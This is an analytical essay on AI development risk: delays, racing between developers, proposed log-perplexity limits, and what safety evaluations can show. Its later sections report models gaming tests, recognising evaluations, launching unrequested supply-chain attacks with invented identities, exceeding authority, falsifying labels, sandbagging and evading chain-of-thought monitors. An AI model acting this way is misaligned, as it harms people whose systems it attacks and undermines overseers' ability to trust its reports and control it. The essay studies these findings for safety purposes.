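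Experts may also disagree about how much the proposed work would reduce the risk. Someone who thinks today's safety methods cannot work on very capable systems will expect little from six more weeks of safety work, and may want to stop development altogether. It therefore helps to ask each expert to estimate both the current risk and the risk that would remain after the proposed work.

The method becomes much less reliable when the stakes are nearly unlimited. If L is a million years of benefits, a six-week delay needs to lower the risk by only about one in nine million to be worthwhile. Nobody can measure a change that small, so almost any story about how the delay might help would justify it. Assuming lifespans of 1,400 years can justify haste just as easily. A developer should distrust a conclusion that depends on such numbers and look for one that still holds when they are much smaller.

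### Risks to people who have not agreed

Even a correct calculation wouldn't settle whether a company may take the risk. In Bostrom's surgery analogy, the patient weighs the odds and consents, but an AI developer would expose everyone to the risk without getting their consent, and would profit from doing so. The people affected also have different interests. Bostrom argues that old, sick or poor people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Jones similarly finds that people with low consumption have more reason to take the risk than rich people.

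A company's interests are a poor guide to everyone else's. Acemoglu and Lensman show that firms adopt a risky technology too early when they bear only part of the damage. Their example is AI-made disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media company. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. A chief executive's willingness to share the danger is therefore weak evidence that the danger is acceptable.

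A developer can reply that nobody has agreed to the risks of delay either. A patient who dies while a company holds back a useful model didn't consent to the wait. Drivers and factories also impose risks on strangers, and a rule requiring everyone's agreement would forbid many ordinary activities.

This is a good argument against demanding unanimous consent, but it doesn't give the company the right to decide alone. Drivers and factories operate under public rules that limit the danger, and their victims can often claim compensation, but nobody could compensate the victims of extinction. For smaller risks, a customer who has read a clear warning about invented summaries can accept that risk or use another product, but Hugging Face never agreed to be a target for another company's agents. A company's claim to decide on its own weakens as the potential harm extends further beyond informed customers.

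### Stop, slow down or carry on

According to Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) call in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms. They argue that developers can train a system's behaviour but can't choose the goals it ends up with, and that if a system more capable than its makers had the wrong goals, they would not get a second attempt. The experiments on goal misgeneralization and reward-seeking support the first claim, since they show training producing goals that nobody intended. They don't show that a catastrophe is nearly certain, because the models in them were much weaker than such a system and researchers could still find and study the fault.

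Bostrom responds to calls for a ban by arguing that people will also die without superintelligence. This argument depends on how likely catastrophe is. If it were as likely as Yudkowsky and Soares believe and safety work made no progress, never launching would be the best choice under Bostrom's own model.

He also lists ways a pause could do harm. A pause that comes too early may make people less willing to pause when it would help. Development could move to less scrupulous companies or countries, or a temporary ban could become permanent. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI might afterward advance in a sudden and more dangerous leap. These are reasons to design a pause carefully, and most apply less to one developer briefly delaying one model.

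*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues for building AI more slowly. Amodei gives two reasons for having become more cautious. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

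Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outside evaluators confirm this. He wants evaluators inside each company first, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt at global coordination. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could have learned little about the dangers from such weak models. He believes researchers can learn so much from current models that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

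In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and on how societies govern them. He therefore rejects the comparison to rolling dice with fixed odds. This argument addresses the right part of the calculation, which is how much a delay lowers the probability of disaster. Amodei opposes a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the world would lose great benefits. He also believes that developers can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

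Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replies that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he says Amodei doesn't explain why care would be enough for superintelligence, or how Anthropic would find out if it weren't. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included every relevant party would be desirable, since the fear of authoritarian states is not an objection to such a pause.

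Evidence from training supports Amodei's claim when developers can see the faults. Anthropic removed some of Claude Mythos Preview's unwanted behaviors with little downside. The evidence is less encouraging for hidden faults, because Anthropic's pre-release audits missed how severe they were. Amodei runs a company that profits from continued development, so the promise to stop would be more convincing if Anthropic said in advance what evidence would make it stop.

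Others see little reason to slow down. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, and expects engineers to make AI safe through gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that systems will have to prove reliable in less important work before anyone trusts them with important decisions. On this view, a system that follows the letter of its instructions but ignores their purpose should fail early, and ordinary tools such as monitoring, restricted access and audits can handle most of the danger.

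Gans's model supports part of this position. If harms appear only in use and people can withdraw the system, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and waiting gives up benefits with no gain in return. Most of the reward hacking that developers have found so far also fits the description, since it is visible and fixable and customers dislike it.

Early failures have not reliably kept flawed systems away from powerful tools. Developers knew their models cheated on tests but still gave them enough access for some to break into other organisations' systems. Models can also behave well in ordinary conversation but badly when they see a grader, so success in less important work may not predict what they do later. The case for carrying on is therefore strongest for limited uses that a developer can monitor and reverse. It is much weaker for giving a model wide access to infrastructure or publishing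 its weights, because by the first serious failure it may be too late to correct the problem.

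## How competition between developers changes the comparison

The break-even rule for a delay assumed that no competitor would release a similar model in the meantime. In practice, if a careful developer slows down, a less careful one may take the lead and build the dangerous system first. People who make this replacement argument judge a developer by its marginal risk, which is the risk its actions add to what others would create anyway. One example is Amodei's concern that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

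### When a delay backfires

Suppose a careful firm is racing a rival, and only the firm that builds a very capable model first can cause a disaster. The careful firm leads with probability q. Its disaster risk is 2%, or 1% if it delays to do more safety work, and the rival's is 5%. The delay also hands the rival the lead with extra probability r. The total risk is then

without the delay: 2% × q + 5% × (1 − q)

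with the delay: 1% × (q − r) + 5% × (1 − q + r)

The delay lowers the risk by one percentage point if the careful firm would have led without it (probability q), but adds four points if it makes that firm lose the lead (probability r), so it reduces the total risk only if r is below q/4. If q is 60%, the total risk without a delay is 3.2%, and the delay reduces it only if r is below 15 percentage points.

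| Extra chance that the rival leads (r) | Total risk with the delay |
|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.6% |
| 5 points | 2.8% |
| 15 points | 3.2% |
| 30 points | 3.8% |

The answer also depends heavily on how careless the rival is. If its risk were 20% instead of 5%, the delay would raise the total once r exceeded about 3 points. If its risk were 2%, the same as the careful firm's without a delay, the delay could not raise the total.

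Nobody can measure these quantities. The careful firm cannot tell a 2% risk from a 1% risk by testing, and it knows even less about the rival's safety work, much of which is secret. The quantity r is the hardest to estimate, because nobody ever sees the same race both with and without the delay.

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks shows how uncertain r can be. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. If he is roughly right, Anthropic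 may lose little of its lead, and the delay is valuable mostly for the safety work done during those weeks.

The example also leaves out two things that favour delay. First, a firm can cause harm without leading the race, so a careful firm's safety work is still useful after a rival overtakes it. Second, followers often depend on leaders. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, which would have outputs from weaker American models to train on and worse algorithms to steal.

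### An argument every firm can use

Any firm that considers itself more careful than its rivals can use the replacement argument, which says that if it delays, a less careful firm may lead instead. Suppose two firms are equally careful and equally likely to lead. Each has a 2% risk, which a delay would cut to 1%, but each believes the other's risk is 5%. If one firm delays alone, its chance of leading falls from 50% to 30%. By its own calculation, this raises the total risk from 3.5% to 3.8%, so neither firm delays. In fact, a delay by one firm would have lowered the total risk from 2% to 1.7%, and a delay by both would have lowered it to 1%.

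This problem rests on a mistake, so developers could solve it with better information about each other's safety work. Commercial pressure is harder to remove. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. In that game, firms still race even if they understand each other perfectly, unless they can make a binding agreement.

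Marginal risk also sets a very low standard. If the careful firm in the first example didn't exist, the rival would always lead and the risk would be 5%. A firm with a risk of 4.9% could therefore claim to make the world safer, provided it didn't make its rival more reckless. A developer that uses this argument should state what level of risk it would refuse to take even if a rival would take it.

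In practice, developers have given considerable weight to the argument that others will go ahead regardless. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to pause, and now takes its lead over competitors into account. In January 2026, Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology* criticised Amodei for making the argument flatly. Amodei may have been right, but the prediction becomes more likely to come true when every leading company gives it as a reason to continue.

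### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models how much safety n rational teams would give up in a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

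A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. The team doesn't care who succeeds when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1. When μ is high, winning depends more on skill than on taking risks. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

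s = μ / (e × n)

or at full safety if that number is 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Know nobody's capability | Know only their own | Know everyone's |
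|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak takes larger risks, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If it took any more care, the second team would find it worthwhile to cut its own safety and overtake.

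This is a weaker argument against asking AI companies to publish their progress than it seems, because ignorance is no longer a realistic alternative. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams were in effect ignorant of their own capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now track their own progress closely, so the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. Publishing raises the danger when μ is 2 and enmity is 1, but lowers it when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5. Nobody knows which values describe today's companies. Companies can also test each other's released models, so secrecy mainly hides the models they haven't released.

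The model also leaves out what most advocates of transparency hope to achieve, since its teams learn about each other's capabilities but not their precautions, and cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs. Publishing progress is therefore easier to justify when companies also publish their safety work or are negotiating a limit. Otherwise, publishing may mainly show a company in second place how close it is to the leader.

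Another weakness of the model is its assumption that precautions only slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong forum discussion, one contributor suggests that teams may need some kinds of safety to build anything effective. Fixing hackable training environments is one example, because these environments waste computing power and produce unreliable models. The objection is much weaker for faults that customers don't notice, because a company can gain time by not fixing them.

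### Anthropic's race to the top

Anthropic responds to the race model by arguing that competition can also improve safety. In what Amodei calls a "race to the top", a company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. Other companies can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry. Amodei also uses recruitment to add pressure, by asking new employees who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

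Amodei distinguishes setting an example on safety from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore leads others to race for superintelligence as well as for safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the acceleration. He also points out that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees but thinks the effect is weaker.

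The disagreement depends on whether the careful firm's influence on its rival lowers the total risk by more than a faster race raises it. In the first example, the total risk without a delay was 3.2%. If the rival follows the careful firm's example and cuts its own risk from 5% to 4%, the total falls to 2.8%. But if the faster race also leaves both firms less time for safety and adds one percentage point to each firm's risk, the total rises to 3.8%. An increase of 0.4 points for each firm would be enough to cancel the benefit.

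Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and says the company has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. The recruitment story plausibly explains how good practices spread, but it comes from the head of the company that benefits from it, and it doesn't account for how much faster rivals have moved because of Anthropic's models. Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he believes only legislation can ensure that companies comply widely.

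### The employees' letter

The replacement argument does not apply if firms slow down together. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement calling for the US government to support international work on technical and governance methods for controlling the speed of automated AI development. One version lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind.

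The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then outrun people's ability to understand or control them. They want the option to buy time, but say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They don't call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so people who disagree about whether to slow down now could sign the same text.

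The letter is useful mainly as evidence of what people inside the companies believe. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly to establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Each firm would then know that its rivals share the worry, and that they know it does too. This could make the two equally careful firms in the example less suspicious of each other. But it doesn't change the commercial incentives, and companies whose employees signed in July could still race afterward.

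Schulman also wanted companies to start designing limits without waiting for the government. Lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws made a similar appeal in a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), which said coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. Amodei cautions that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

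### A common limit based on prediction

Any agreement to slow down needs something to measure. On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed log-perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text or code that was not in its training data. The model reads the data one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and gives a probability to each possible next token. If p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then

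log-perplexity = the average of −ln(p) over all tokens

Lower scores are better, and a model that always gave the right next token a probability of 100% would score 0. If a model gives the right token a probability of 80% in one place and 20% in another, its score is the average of 0.22 and 1.61, or about 0.92.

OpenAI has used this measure for years to track pretraining. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* explains that the company's published scores come from held-out internal code. The table's third column converts each score to a typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean), assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

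| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.70 to 0.68 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's latent abilities and that later training mostly draws them out. Tests keep being replaced as models master them, but he expects log-perplexity to stay informative even if AI systems do most of the research. He expects further transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and that safety research probably won't keep up.

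Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or software read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. He expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse as models improve, and he expects models to recognise tests more often. He doesn't say the first limit should be at 0.70, although the window is an obvious place to consider.

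### Problems with the measure

The easiest objection to address is that companies use different tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens. Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its score per token. Suppose two models predict the same file equally well, and their values of −ln(p) each add up to 1,000 over the file. If one tokeniser splits the file into 1,250 tokens, that model's score is 1,000/1,250, or 0.80. If the other splits it into 1,500, the second model scores 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit of 0.70, although it predicts the file no better.

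OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this isn't hard. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests dividing by the text's size in bytes instead of its number of tokens. Microsoft also tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokeniser. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, so two companies can compare models directly when they cooperate.

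The choice of test data is harder to settle. A model can predict one company's code well and another kind of text badly, so *Paloma* (Magnusson et al., 2023) introduced a benchmark covering 546 domains of English and code. A shared limit would need test data that represents many uses and that no company has trained on.

A more serious objection, when the concern is misspecified objectives, is that log-perplexity doesn't measure what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without improving their score. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores on OpenAI's graph. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period therefore seems to have come from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A limit on log-perplexity alone wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning, the stage in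 which models learn to exploit their graders. A company could stop pretraining just short of the limit and then run as much reinforcement learning as it liked in hackable environments. The "other measurements" in Pachocki's proposal would have to cover this, but he doesn't name them.

Goodhart's law applies here too, because developers normally want a lower log-perplexity score, but a company close to the limit would want a higher one. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks a company could easily worsen its score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about. Manheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks log-perplexity is harder to game than most alternatives. An evaluator with access to the training run might detect the sabotage, but one who sees only the final score probably would not.

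Even an honest score may not show how dangerous a model is. Researchers have considered forecasts of performance on actual tasks unreliable, according to *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025). The paper found that a simple formula could predict several benchmark results directly from the training budget. This is encouraging for forecasting, but it doesn't identify the score at which a new danger will appear. Pachocki says it wasn't clear in advance which abilities would emerge at which score. The score also has an unknown minimum, because some of the data is inherently unpredictable, and small improvements near that minimum could bring large gains in ability.

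Stein-Perlman also objects to limiting finished models while research continues, because better algorithms would keep accumulating. Bostrom raised the same worry about pauses in general, and Stein-Perlman adds that the theft of those algorithms would probably end the pause suddenly. He would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research. This limit would address the accumulation of algorithms more directly, but it could also slow safety research unless the rules exempt it.

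The proposal doesn't specify which milestone would lift the limit, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). If companies choose the milestone only when they reach the limit, each will have a strong reason to prefer one it has already met. Publishing the scores is still worthwhile in the meantime, because they let outsiders see when a company's pretraining is speeding up.

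A limit also weakens the replacement argument only for the companies that keep to it. If all the leading American developers stop at the same point, none loses its place to another, and r falls to nearly zero among them. Developers outside the agreement can still catch up. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so the lead would probably survive a shared delay of a few weeks, but it would not survive one of several years. Lifland believes that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and concludes that the agreement will probably have to include China.

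## What evaluations can show before a decision

A limit on log-perplexity concerns only how capable a model is. A developer also needs separate evaluations of what the model tends to do with its capabilities and whether the company's safeguards would stop it.

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries. In AISI's Zero Energy test, for example, a model must break into a simulated company network with no deliberately planted weaknesses. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI ran the models with their safeguards disabled.

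Tendency tests measure what a model does when nobody has asked it to misbehave. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test in which a second model blocks a coding agent's command as unsafe. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra in none.

Safeguard tests measure whether protections hold when someone, or the model itself, tries to defeat them. The number of attempts matters because attackers can try again. Gray Swan hid malicious instructions in material that agents read, and estimated that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If attempts were independent, a defence that failed against 0.6% of single attempts would have about the same failure rate over 15 attempts as Astra's.

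Each kind of test can inform all four of a developer's decisions, but in different ways:

| Decision | Capability tests | Tendency tests | Safeguard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Forecasts from earlier models | Bad habits earlier models learned | Whether the training software can contain an agent |
| Continue the run | Abilities of saved checkpoints | Whether bad habits are growing | Whether monitors still catch staged misconduct |
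| Use the model internally | Damage it could do with the company's access | Behaviour on the company's own work | Whether access limits and monitors hold |
| Release it | Harm that outsiders could do with it | Behaviour on customers' tasks | Whether protections survive attack |

OpenAI now runs alignment evaluations that can block internal use of a model. A developer that plans to publish a model's weights also has to test whether its safeguards still work after other people train the model further. AISI found that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

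### Three answers to one capability test

Reward hacking can spoil a capability test, as METR (2026) found when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. With so much cheating, the estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

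| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | outside the reliable range |

None of these methods is clearly right. Scoring the cheated tasks as failures can underestimate Sol, which might have solved some of them honestly. Scoring them as successes credits it with skills it didn't show, and discarding them leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the lowest figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

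Suppose a developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 50 hours. Sol would be well below that threshold by the standard method and above it by the other two. Choosing the scoring method beforehand would keep the developer from picking the convenient answer afterwards, but it wouldn't make the estimate more accurate. When the answer changes with the method, the safer course is to act as if the model has crossed the threshold until other evidence shows that it hasn't.

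METR also considered benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI. From these it judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, and so could not fully automate AI research or reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. That judgement is reasonable, but a trend is poor evidence about whether a particular model has departed from it. METR's earlier estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, could support a low-risk judgement much better.

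Even when a model doesn't cheat, a capability test shows only what the model managed with the tools and budget it had. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, but Astra did. AISI describes the results as minimum capabilities. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* had found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened", but Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy took 42.6 hours, so a tester with a smaller budget could also have recorded a failure.

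Scores can also overstate what a model can do. A misconfigured router in Zero Energy gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. When Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known software flaws, OpenAI worried that the problems had leaked into its training data, so it built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws.

### What a clean record proves

Evaluations of tendencies are hardest to interpret when no run fails. If each run independently fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. This is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

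| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Failures this allows in a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A thousand clean runs may be enough to approve a model that summarises documents, but they are far too few for an agent that will do a million jobs with access to live infrastructure, if one failure in a thousand could be serious.

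The bound assumes that the runs are independent. If a developer runs 20 tasks 50 times each, and the outcome depends mostly on the task, it has closer to 20 observations than 1,000, and the bound is about 14%. The bound also assumes that the monitor detects every failure. If the monitor detects only half of them, the bound for 1,000 clean runs doubles to 0.6%.

More fundamentally, the bound applies only to the conditions tested. Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on AI model welfare in which it could falsify data labels. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which gives a bound of 0.015%. Without the explanation, Astra falsified labels on the same task in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, which is about 11 times the bound.

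Repeating an evaluation won't reveal cheating that its tasks never trigger. Suppose 1% of real tasks are impossible, and a model cheats on a tenth of those but never on anything else. It will cheat 1,000 times in a million real tasks, but a developer that tests only solvable tasks will never see it.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, creates a similar gap between tests and real use. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, evaluators can't learn from those runs how it behaves otherwise. At maximum reasoning effort, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 50.6% of Apollo's samples. At that rate, only about 494 of 1,000 clean runs would be informative, and the upper bound on the rate of bad behaviour would rise from 0.3% to 0.6%.

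Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes that the model writes down every suspicion that it is being tested. If the model recognised the remaining tests without saying so, all 1,000 runs would be uninformative. The problem also seems to be growing. At the next lower reasoning setting, the rate was 41.1% for Astra and 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo, which had three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

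Recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better, because a model that believes nothing around it is real may be careless or attack something. This makes it harder to interpret AISI's September 2026 test of Astra, one of the most informative outside tests of tendencies so far.

AISI put models in simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Other language models simulated all the tools, so no real system was in reach. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, corrupting software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Nobody had asked for these attacks. Astra invented identities to deceive developers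 and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The system card gives different figures for AISI's testing, and the two sets should not be averaged. In the system card's figures, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The clearer rule made the behaviour much less frequent. But two cases in 500 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.05% to 1.4%, and even the lower rate would mean about 500 attacks in a million runs.

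One of OpenAI's own tests ranked the models in the opposite order to AISI's. OpenAI took very hard hacking problems and planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that the model had no authority to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol attacked that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Both organisations were testing whether a model that is stuck will attack something out of bounds, and both had switched off the cyber safeguards. Which model a developer considered safer would have depended on which result it had. OpenAI says it didn't build training environments to match its test, though its training does penalise cheating. Astra may have learned to leave one kind of target alone without learning to respect limits in general.

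AISI regards simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that the target is fake, the 29.2% figure is much weaker evidence about real systems. But in real incidents, models from other developers have wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model's belief that it is in a test therefore gives little protection to the people whose systems it might attack.

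### Reading the model's reasoning

Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought for such beliefs and for plans to cheat. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) pointed out that this monitoring was one of the only ways investigators could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* introduced tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals, and examined how this changes with pretraining, reinforcement learning and extra computation at the time of use. In one type of test, researchers add a hint to a task, and a second model, the monitor, judges whether the hint influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. OpenAI found that monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only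 actions, and that longer reasoning generally revealed more. It also reported that researchers worry that changes in training or further scaling could destroy this advantage.

Astra gives some support to that worry. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the model as better aligned than Sol but harder to monitor. Astra tends to write shorter reasoning and often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. Much, but not all, of the difference in monitorability disappears when the two models' reasoning is equally long.

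Astra also has far more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI told models to write their reasoning in a particular form, such as alternating capital and small letters. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. It can also do much harder tasks than earlier models could without writing any reasoning. This control grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI hasn't established why. The company is fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning.

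To test its monitors, OpenAI told Astra to sabotage a reconstructed version of the company's systems while doing an ordinary coding job, and to hide the sabotage. Astra was substantially better than Sol at evading monitors that read only its reasoning. A sensitive monitor designed for this test, which also saw the actions, caught nearly everything. The monitoring OpenAI uses in practice was less reliable, and Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that pages the security team. Some misconduct, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, leaves little trace in actions. Astra did this when told to, and the monitors didn't detect it, which is a problem for any capability threshold that relies on the model trying its best.

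OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from experiments in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they show an ability more than a tendency. But in some cases Astra tried to evade a monitor merely because it knew the monitor was there, which Sol did not do. OpenAI released Astra anyway because it scored better on respecting restrictions. Some of those scores depend on monitors that read the model's reasoning, which weakens that defence.

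### How much a pass should count

METR offers a good argument for relying on evaluations. Sol's faults, which included concealing misbehaviour, were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected them and shared them with METR. METR considers this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. OpenAI can also point out that Astra improved on several kinds of test, including some that OpenAI wrote after training ended.

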